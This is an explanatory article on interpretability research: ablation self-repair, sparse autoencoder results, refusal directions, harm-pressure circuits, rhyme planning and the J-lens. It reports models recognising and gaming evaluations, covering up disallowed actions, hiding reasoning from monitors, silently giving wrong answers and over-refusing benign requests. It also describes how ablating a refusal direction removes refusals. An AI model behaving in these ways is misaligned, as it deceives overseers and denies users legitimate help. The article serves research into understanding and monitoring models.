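Either component can produce the full score, so a researcher who ablates one at a time sees no change and may conclude that neither matters. The score disappears only when both are ablated. This is self-repair, as in the backup heads of GPT-2 small. The XOR network has a simpler form of redundancy, because both of its circuits are always active and neither has to respond to the loss of the other.

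Holding B at its normal value of 0 while ablating A would reveal A's contribution, but the researcher has to know about B to do this. Testing every pair of components is possible in a small model, but the compute required grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

Researchers also cannot correct for self-repair by multiplying their ablation results by a fixed factor. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied individual attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. Self-repair was usually incomplete, and its size varied greatly between prompts. On some prompts, the later components added more than the ablation had removed. Part of the self-repair came from a routine rescaling step before the unembedding. Removing one contribution can shrink the residual stream, and the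 rescaling then enlarges what remains. This step alone could restore up to 30 percent of a head's direct effect, without any backup component.

### Methods can find structure in untrained networks

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their analysis divided the scan into 8,064 small volumes and tested each one for activity. Sixteen passed a threshold that about one in a thousand should pass by chance, and some of them were in the salmon's brain. With so many tests, we would expect about eight false positives even if the tests were independent. None of the sixteen passed after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

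*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) collects cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders, attribution methods and even causal analyses produced plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. Méloux and colleagues view an explanation as a statistical estimate, so they think researchers should report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives, such as a network with random weights.

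Heap and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary transformers and on transformers of the same design with random weights. A language model then labelled the dictionary entries, and an automated test measured how well each label predicted where its entry would be active. The scores for random and trained transformers were similar across models from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters.

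One possible reason is that text already has a sparse structure, and a random network preserves much of it. An entry that is active only on the word "Paris" is easy to label, whether or not the network learned anything about Paris. A high labelling score alone is therefore poor evidence of a learned feature, though the entries found in trained models may still be meaningful. Changing an entry in a trained model can alter its answers in a sensible way, which can't happen in a random network because its answers aren't sensible to begin with.

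### Sparse autoencoders in practical tasks

Even a faithful dictionary must rebuild a model's activations accurately enough to be useful. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI replaced activations in GPT-4 with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The rebuilt versions lost so much of the information that later layers use that GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

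In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested whether the dictionaries were useful despite such errors. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. They compared ordinary linear probes with probes that could use only a few entries from a sparse autoencoder. They expected the autoencoder probes to handle unfamiliar prompts better, because a classifier built from meaningful features should rely less on accidental patterns. Instead, the ordinary probes did better. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half of the gap.

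Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about steering in *AxBench*, a benchmark that measures how well different methods make a model write about a chosen concept. Simple baselines beat the sparse autoencoders, and writing an instruction in the prompt worked best. A later paper, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, disputes this comparison.

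Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reviews the team's work with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 trying to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, without knowing how low the error needed to be or what a small improvement meant. The researchers think they would have learned more, and sooner, from practical tasks. They also found autoencoders disappointing for unlearning (making a model forget hazardous knowledge). But they still consider them powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's representations of which people and places it knows facts about. For a property researchers can already name, they recommend building a dataset and testing for that property directly.

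Simpler alternatives have limits too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected single neurons without training a dictionary or a probe. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further, arguing that the field misread the evidence that led it away from neurons.

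### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

DeepMind's interpretability team once aimed to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had moved away from that goal by July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him. He hoped instead that researchers could pick up 90 percent of the concepts a model uses 90 percent of the time, and that other safety methods would fill the gaps.

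In the December post, the team attributes the change partly to disappointing results, both its own and other people's. The researchers say near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach. Features may be spread across several layers, sparse autoencoders' errors show no sign of disappearing, and self-repair makes ablations hard to interpret. Models have also become harder to analyse, because an answer may now depend on a long chain of written reasoning and many calls to outside tools. The team does not rule out that the ambitious approach will work eventually, but regards it as one bet among several.

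Another part of the explanation is that incomplete understanding had proved useful. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had fallen to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a core difficulty with such experiments is verifying that the new behaviour comes from reduced awareness of the test and isn't a side effect of the steering. Steering could have caused some of the 8 percent by disturbing the model in other ways.

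Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change in priorities a year later, on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had mainly tried to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside studies of model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

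Lindsey's reasons have more to do with the need for interpretability tools. Claude and other systems had exploited real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Reading a model's written reasoning had also become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the thinking happens only in the activations, the need for tools that read them becomes more urgent, even if nobody fully understands the network.

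### Should researchers judge explanations by their usefulness?

DeepMind's answer is to test interpretability on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for more important future ones. For example, researchers can try to find a hidden goal that someone else has given a model. A proxy task can also aim at understanding, as long as the explanation makes a prediction that could fail. In their study of small networks, Méloux and colleagues considered a similar position, that we may not need a unique explanation if we only want one that predicts behaviour and lets us change it.

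A proxy can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to a model's explicit thought "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception entirely.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that a tool for turning activations into words can invent the thinking it is supposed to monitor. He wants researchers to commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* worried about its effect on science and doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

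Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answered six sceptical positions. To people who think that complex networks can't be explained, he replied that a neural network is a closed, deterministic system that humans built, and so should be easier to understand than a living organism. Complete access to a network is a real advantage. It allowed Méloux and colleagues to find 85 circuits in one network, but it gave them no basis for preferring one over the others.

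Potts, who also co-wrote the reply to Makelov and colleagues, had better evidence against the claim that interpretability never improves models. Zeiler and Fergus used an attribution method to design a leading image classifier in 2013, and the discovery of induction heads contributed to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. But he conceded that he had no success story for safety. When GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, OpenAI noticed the problem in its behaviour and fixed it through training and a new system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for it. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, Potts would rely on adversarial behavioural testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. The Sonnet 4.5 case, in which a behavioural test did fail, is close to what he had in mind.

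Usefulness is a good standard for deciding whether to use a tool, but it is less help in choosing between explanations that have worked equally well on the tests so far. The two circuits in the XOR network predict the same answers from the network. They differ only in what they predict will happen when someone changes a particular neuron, so a researcher has to change that neuron to tell them apart.

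### Checks for a claim of control

Eftekharizadeh's comparison with scrambled labels is one way to check a claim that a direction controls a behaviour. The table adds checks for the other failures:

| Check | Result that would weaken the claim |
|---|---|
| Repeat the whole procedure with scrambled labels or on an untrained model | The effect or score is almost as large |
| Find the direction again with a new random seed and different examples | The new direction has a different effect |
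| Patch the whole component as well as the single direction | Only the single direction has an effect, which suggests an unused route |
| Ablate possible backups together, and repeat with later components held at their normal values | The estimated importance changes greatly |
| Use new topics, longer texts and indirect wording | The effect disappears |
| Measure performance on unrelated tasks | The intervention changes those answers too |
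| Try an instruction in the prompt or a simple probe | The simpler method does the same job, so the new one adds little in practice |

A failed check does not always refute the claim. For instance, patching a whole component may have no effect because the patch also copies something that counteracts the direction. Researchers would then need path patching to separate the two. They should also write down the effect size they expect before running the final test. If they adjusted the layer, steering strength and prompts until the direction worked, success on those prompts was guaranteed, so they can test the claim only on prompts that played no part in the adjustments.

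## Which circuits that control a behaviour have been found?

Refusing a request and planning a rhyme are useful test cases for claims of control. Several teams have studied each behaviour using different models and methods, and their results do not fully agree.

### Wrong answers under harm pressure

A model can withhold information without openly refusing. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a simple case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024. They assembled 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which the model answered correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. They call this harm pressure.

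A score of 48.1 percent is about what guessing between two options would give, and it does not show why the model failed. The errors might be strategic or a side effect of safety training. A strategic system could hide the answer better by choosing at random than by always choosing wrongly, because a user who knew that the model was always wrong could take the other option. Goel and colleagues hoped that tracing the computation would show whether the model reasoned about how to withhold the answer.

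On an ordinary multiple-choice question, certain attention heads carry the letter of the right option to the position where the model answers. The key at the right option contains a "correct answer" feature, and the query at the answering position contains a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer. These features match, so the right option gets a high attention score.

The "correct answer" feature became weaker in the harmful context, but it was still more active on the right option in 93 percent of the questions. This is evidence against one possible explanation of the errors, that the context changed which option the model represented as correct.

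The attention heads gave both options similar attention, and often slightly more to the wrong one, so something was interfering with the heads themselves. If they had selected the right option and a later component, such as the final MLP, had reversed the choice, they would still have attended mainly to the right option.

The researchers traced the interference to a feature they call "refuse and redirect", which is active in ordinary conversations when the assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. This feature interacts with features that detect harmful phrases. When a query contains "refuse and redirect" and a key contains a harm-detection feature, the attention score falls. At a typical answer-selecting head, this effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The researchers had expected "refuse and redirect" to counteract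 the "correct answer" feature, but that interaction was negligible.

To see how this changes the answer, suppose the right option activates harm detection more strongly because it would help the user do harm.

| Contribution to the attention score | Right option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct answer" matched with the need for an answer | +3 | +1 |
| Harm detection matched with "refuse and redirect" | −2.5 | −0.3 |
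| Total | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Without the harmful statement, only the first row applies, and the right option wins by 3 to 1. Adding the statement makes the wrong option win narrowly, even though the model still represents the right one as correct.

If this account is right, suppressing "refuse and redirect" should restore the right answers, and doing so raised accuracy from 48.1 to 93 percent. The result was the same when the researchers suppressed the feature only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. This second experiment ties the errors to those heads, because the feature could still affect the output by other routes.

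The account also predicts that making the wrong option seem more harmful will help, by lowering its score. When Goel and colleagues strengthened harm detection on the wrong option, accuracy rose to 81 percent. But weakening the harm-detection feature on the right option did not consistently help. They suggest that the model may assess harm with many features across many layers, so suppressing one leaves the others in place. They also found that error terms interact with "refuse and redirect" in ways they have not fully characterised.

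For these 129 questions, there is good evidence that part of the mechanism has been identified and that a feature controls whether the model answers correctly. The evidence covers only one model and one format, and Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. They found some hints that the mechanism is more general. A feature for users listing medical symptoms interacts with "refuse and redirect" in a similar way, and in those conversations the model usually declines to diagnose and recommends a doctor. They saw a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one.

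Harm pressure had no effect on the base model, the version before developers train it to act as an assistant. It answered every question correctly with or without the harmful statement. The researchers don't know whether the later training created the mechanism or extended an existing one to new situations.

### Is there a single refusal direction?

Most research on refusal concerns open refusals, such as "I cannot help with that". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made the best-known claim about them in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found a single direction in each that mediated refusal. Removing that direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that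 yoga can be dangerous.

This was strong evidence of control because it covered many models and a range of requests, and the researchers reported little effect on other abilities. But like the France swap, it did not identify a circuit. It also did not rule out other directions.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, did find others, identifying whole cones of directions that mediate refusal in several model families. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions in which none has a negative weight. If the basic directions were [1, 0] and [0, 1], the cone would contain [0.6, 0.8] but not [0.6, −0.8].

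Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for refusal directions that work independently, meaning that each stays unaffected when someone intervenes on the others. Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent, because later layers can turn a change along one into a change along the other. They found several independent directions, which suggests that refusal depends on more than one mechanism.

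Another reason to doubt that a single direction fully explains refusal is that harmful and harmless instructions differ both in whether the request is harmful and in whether the model is about to refuse. A direction that separates the two groups could represent either property. Zhao and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two properties in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Adding their harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions, as adding the refusal direction did, but in Qwen2 and Llama 2 it caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. In another task they built, steering along the two directions had opposite effects on the model's replies, which suggests that the directions represent different properties.

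*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) attempts to extend this result to models that write out their reasoning. It reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. A similarity of 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular, so these are nearly unrelated. Steering along the harm direction reversed 33 percent of judgments in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and, at first, 23 percent in a Llama model with 8 billion. But it reversed none of the Llama model's judgments in a stricter test that matched the steering strength and included a random direction for comparison, so only the Qwen result now supports the claim that this direction causally affects judgments.

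Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, for example because a request is too vague or assumes that the model has a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The sets covered safety, missing abilities, incomplete questions and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

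Yet the directions had much the same effect. With any of the 11 added, Gemma refused at least 92 percent of the requests it should refuse and at least 93 percent of the benign ones. (In the other two models, the direction for incomplete requests was clearly weaker than the rest.) The way the model refused depended on the direction. Directions from requests that treat the model as human led it to emphasise that it is not human, and directions from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion. Some of the safety directions produced moral judgments.

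Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why different directions had such similar effects. They found a small group of features that were active across many kinds of refusal, and a larger group that were active in only one or a few kinds, such as legal disclaimers. Each direction mixes the shared features with some of the specific ones. Steering with the refusal features raised the refusal rate much more than steering with the same number of random features. Suppressing the direction for safety refusals left 30 to 50 percent of refusals of vague or impossible requests in place, so those refusals must depend partly on something else.

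*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) partly supports the 2024 claim. Suppressing one direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 percent, without making the model refuse any benign ones. The directions for harmful requests were also highly consistent across tasks. But when the model wrongly refused a benign request, its activations resembled those for requests it answered, so a single direction does not describe both kinds of refusal well.

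Even where one direction controls refusal, the control is crude. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the main safety direction, it refused all 100 prompts that called for a refusal and all 100 that didn't. The direction determined whether the model refused, but steering along it did not make the model any better at telling which requests were harmful.

### How harm features lead to a refusal

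In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to trace the computation that produces refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one prompt, they asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model will advertise either product alone, but it refuses this request because the two react to form a toxic gas.

Lindsey and colleagues examined 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that regularly contributed to refusals. Some respond to a particular kind of harm, such as a hidden way into a computer system, and are active mostly in ordinary text. These feed more general features that respond when a user makes a harmful request, which then activate features for refusing. They conclude that the mechanism is more complicated than a single linear classifier.

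They suspect that the model learns about many kinds of harm from ordinary text, and that later training connects this knowledge to a general feature for harmful requests. Dictionaries they trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. Joad and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Kissane and colleagues, who found that base models already refuse fairly often and that refusal directions from assistant models also work in base models, so later training may have strengthened existing circuits.

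Lindsey and colleagues found another circuit, which controls whether the model declines to answer a question. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it cannot find a record of him. "Can't answer" features seem to be active by default in conversations with a user, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for a known person suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers "Basketball".

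When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers infer that they found only part of the mechanism. Their results are better evidence that the interventions can turn a refusal into an invented answer than that they can turn an answer into a refusal.

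### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Refusal circuits respond to something already in the prompt. Planning would require a representation of something that the model has not written yet. Lindsey and colleagues looked for one in rhyming couplets, where the second line has to make sense and also end in the right sound. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku this first line:

*He saw a carrot and had to grab it,*

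The model continued:

*His hunger was like a starving rabbit*

In Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph for a rhyming couplet, features for the sound of "it" activated features for possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then contributed to the final word. The researchers had expected the model to improvise the second line, writing something plausible word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

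To check the graph, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features at the newline and added a "green" feature from another poem. This made the model more likely to end the line with "green". The same change at other positions did not affect the final word. This is evidence that later computations take the word from the newline and that the intervention did not simply make "green" more likely everywhere.

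The planned word also affected the words that led up to it. "Rabbit" features helped produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model planned for "habit" instead. When it rewrote the whole line, the sentence structure changed to suit the new ending.

They repeated the experiment with "rabbit" and "green" on a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the planned word 70 percent of the time. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which fits the scene but loses the rhyme. Other lines were clumsier, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". One line they show for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

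These results show that the model uses the representation, and they identify part of the mechanism. The interventions also gave a form of control across different poems, succeeding in 70 percent of cases. It is less clear how often the model plans this way without intervention, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other poems, the model may not have planned, or the replacement model may have lacked features for the planned words. The researchers also say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are a biased sample of successes.

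### Do other models plan?

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) proposed a stricter definition of planning. A model must have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to write that word later (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to write earlier text that prepares for the word (backward planning).

Their example is the text "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing this representation might stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would be just as likely to write "is" without it. The representation would therefore meet the condition for forward planning but not the one for backward planning. A probe that predicts future words doesn't establish either kind of planning, since a probe could also predict the output of a model that always writes the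 same word.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the tasks required the model to look only one or two words ahead. In one, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", so it had to choose "an" before writing "accountant". In another, it had to choose between "is" and "are" before giving the number of dogs remaining.

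Only the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded consistently, writing "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Smaller models could also fail after finding the right answer, for example by working out that one dog was left but writing "there are 1 dog".

The researchers found features for the planned word, such as "accountant", that were active before the model wrote the article. Removing these features made the correct "an" less likely, and increasing them to five times their usual strength helped models that had chosen the wrong article. Increasing random features by the same factor did not help. Both interventions had little effect when the correct article was "a", which the models tended to write anyway.

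Hanna and Ameisen tested the objection that the "accountant" feature might push directly towards "an" merely because the two words often occur together. When they strengthened the planned word while holding all other features fixed, the effect became much smaller, so most of it must pass through other features, such as those for writing "a" or "an". They also considered whether the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. This explanation seems less likely for "there is 1 dog left", where they also found planning. They had less success on a similar Spanish task with "el" and "la".

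Couplets gave a different result. Given 985 first lines on 43 topics, the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 percent of them with a full rhyme. Its circuit does little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, the model attends back to the end of the first line and retrieves the sound it needs. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to see this kind of improvisation in Claude.

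Hanna and Ameisen could still change the rhyme in advance by replacing the sound features at the end of the first line. With this steering, the larger models used the new rhyme in up to about 40 percent of cases, which counts as forward planning. To test for backward planning, where the model also chooses earlier words to prepare for the rhyme, they removed the last word from the original second line and from the one written under steering, then had the steered model complete both. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, that rhyme should have been more likely there. It was about equally likely after both lines, so they concluded that there was no strong backward planning.

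Hanna and Ameisen found some planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for a particular upcoming word, such as "night" before "in the night". Adding such features to the beginnings of children's stories sometimes made the models write a suitable whole phrase, and larger models did so more often. The effect depended on the steering strength, and they say more work is needed to confirm what these features do.

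Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters, on rhyming couplets. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the newline. The probes worked in the largest model of every family, and their advantage over probes at later positions grew with model size. On general text, similar probes did no better than word frequencies at predicting eight words ahead.

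Ma and Rui then used activation patching to find out whether the models use this information. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended with "fright" in one prompt and "fear" in the other. They copied activations from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt, either at the last word of the line or at the newline, and counted how often the model's next line rhymed with "fear". They tested five such pairs with 20 samples each. The table gives the results for four of the models, with activations copied at every layer.

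| Model | Rhyme changed by patching the last word | Rhyme changed by patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the newline. In the others, patching the newline changed the rhyme in at most 7 percent of samples. Those models can get the sound from the last word of the first line, so a rhyme does not have to be stored at the newline, even though a probe can find one there. This agrees with the circuit that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen, and with Maar and colleagues, who located the information at the last word in most open models of up to 30 billion parameters.

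In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the transfer of the rhyme to five attention heads that read from the last word and write to the newline. Patching one head at a time had no measurable effect, but patching the specific path through all five changed the rhyme in 57 percent of samples. Replacing the whole activation at the best single layer changed it in 63 percent, so patching the path achieved 90 percent of that effect. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

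This is more specific evidence about a mechanism than a successful steering experiment alone would provide. But it comes from five pairs of prompts, and the researchers leave open whether the model reads the newline in the same way during ordinary generation. They also did not test whether the planned rhyme affects the words before it. Gemma-3-27B therefore passes Hanna and Ameisen's test for forward planning, but nobody has shown that it passes their test for backward planning in couplets.

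Larger models seem to plan more, but size cannot be the only cause, because Llama-3.1-70B showed no sign of using the newline and is much larger than Gemma-3-27B. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because the model always receives the correct earlier words and so never has to continue from its own bad choices. Reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own output, may encourage planning more. None of these experiments covered the leading models of 2026, so they set no upper limit on how far ahead current systems plan.

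### Why a switch or a stored word is not yet an agent

An agent would choose its answer for the effect it expected the answer to have. None of the components that Goel and colleagues identified in the harm-pressure circuit represents what the user will learn from the answer. The circuit seems to respond to its input regardless of the effect the answer will have.

Their account is incomplete, so it doesn't prove that the model has no such representation. Researchers could test for one by keeping the harmful wording and changing the consequences. The prompt might say that the user already has the correct answer and wants to check a worksheet. If the model still failed as often, that would suggest it was reacting to harmful phrases. If it stopped failing, researchers would have to find out whether it had predicted the effect of its answer or had only recognised a less threatening kind of request.

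The rhyme experiments come closer to agency. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a representation of the final word influences the choice of earlier words, and adding the representation of "green" to different poems leads to different lines with the same ending. The model seems to work towards a target, although a learned association could produce much of this behaviour. Animals often appear in comparisons, so a "rabbit" feature could make "like" more probable even if the model does not represent that "like" will make it easier to end on "rabbit". The experiments also do not show that the model tries out several possible lines and compares where each would lead, as a chess program does with moves.

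The target also applies to only one line of a poem that the user asked for, and there is no evidence that it affects what the model does afterwards. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets in the same models, and they describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal. An agent could still be made of many specialised circuits, but something would have to coordinate them in pursuit of a goal. Neither the refusal experiments nor the rhyme experiments tested for such coordination.

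## Is there a central system that directs and monitors a model's reasoning?

A central system could coordinate a model's specialised circuits by gathering information from the rest of the network, deciding what to do with it and checking the results. Neuroscientists have a theory of how the brain shares information between its specialised parts, and in 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported a similar mechanism in Claude.

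### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, starts from the fact that brains do most of their work unconsciously. Specialised processors recognise faces, parse sentences and keep the body upright, each largely on its own. According to the theory, a person becomes conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processors can read. For example, someone who consciously hears a phone ring can describe the sound, guess who is calling and decide whether to answer. The workspace can hold only a little information at once, so pieces of information compete to enter it.

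In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache list two abilities that a machine would need in order to be conscious under this theory. The first is global availability, which lets the machine select a piece of information and use it flexibly. The second is self-monitoring, which lets it gather information about itself, such as whether it has made an error. A system can have the first without the second, as with a library catalogue that makes information available to every reader but doesn't detect its own mistakes.

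In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a workspace in Claude, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Experimenters usually find out whether a person was conscious of something by asking them, so the team began with representations the model could put into words. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

### How the Jacobian lens reads an activation

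The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns an activation from a middle layer into a ranked list of words. An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to the activation, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works well near the end of the network, but the model represents information in a different format in earlier layers, so the logit lens often produces meaningless fragments there.

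The J-lens corrects for this by estimating what the remaining layers usually do. Suppose someone changes the residual stream very slightly at layer *l* and position *t*. The change passes through the later layers and alters the final residual stream at that position and at later ones. For a very small change this relationship is linear, so a matrix, the Jacobian, can describe it. Gurnee and colleagues compute the average

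*J*ₗ = mean of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text, over all starting positions *t*, and over all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards. To read an activation *h*ₗ, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J*ₗ *h*ₗ))

Here norm is the routine rescaling and *W*ᵤ is the unembedding. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each row of the matrix *W*ᵤ*J*ₗ is the J-lens vector for one token, such as "spider", and is a direction in the residual stream.

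The averaging is the important step. Take an invented residual stream with two entries, in which the first raises the score of "legs" and the second raises the score of "spider". In one prompt, the later layers add twice the second entry to the first, and in another they subtract it. The two Jacobians are

[1, 2; 0, 1] and [1, −2; 0, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows, and their average is [1, 0; 0, 1]. Now consider the activation [0.5, 2]. The first prompt's own Jacobian turns it into [4.5, 2] and ranks "legs" first. The average leaves it at [0.5, 2] and ranks "spider" first. The average has removed what one particular prompt does with the second entry and kept its general tendency to make the model say "spider".

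A method that predicts a model's next word better can be worse at finding the intermediate steps in its reasoning. The tuned lens, which researchers train to match the model's final output, is the best predictor at every layer. But on a prompt where the model had to identify Mars as an intermediate step to reach the answer "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from the early middle layers onwards. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

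The J-lens can also pick up content unrelated to the text the model is writing. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to work out 3² − 2 without writing it out while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it gave the rest of "crookedly".

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the method. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and an idea without a short name may not appear at all. The output is also unordered, so a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't specify how the three are related. Some lists make no sense to a human reader, including most of those from the first third of the network.

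### What is the J-space?

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than entries in its residual stream. The J-lens vectors could therefore combine to reproduce almost any activation, and in many different ways. To get a meaningful description, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few vectors at a time. The J-space is the set of activations that a sum of at most *k* J-lens vectors can produce, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space part is the nearest point in this set, and its remainder is the difference between the two.

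Each choice of *k* vectors gives a cone, like the cones of refusal directions, and the J-space is the union of these cones. It uses the same residual stream and neurons as everything else in the model, although its name suggests a separate compartment.

The researchers call their choice of *k*, the number of J-lens vectors used in the reconstruction, somewhat arbitrary. They usually use 25 or fewer, because in the middle layers a 26th vector typically improves the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. These vectors explain at most 10 percentage points more of the activations' variance than random directions do. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, cautions against reading this as 10 percent of the model's dimensions or information.

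Several vectors can reflect the same idea, so 25 vectors do not amount to 25 separate ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the J-lens lists at any comma, and only one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared after it had read the first few, including ones it had not reached yet. The model seems to have represented the category, which the lens displayed as many animal names. When the list switched to colours, the animals largely disappeared after a single colour.

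### Do later computations use the J-space?

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the concepts found with the lens by swapping them. They measured how far an activation extended along two J-lens vectors, exchanged the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. If the amounts were 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", the swap made them 0.5 and 3.

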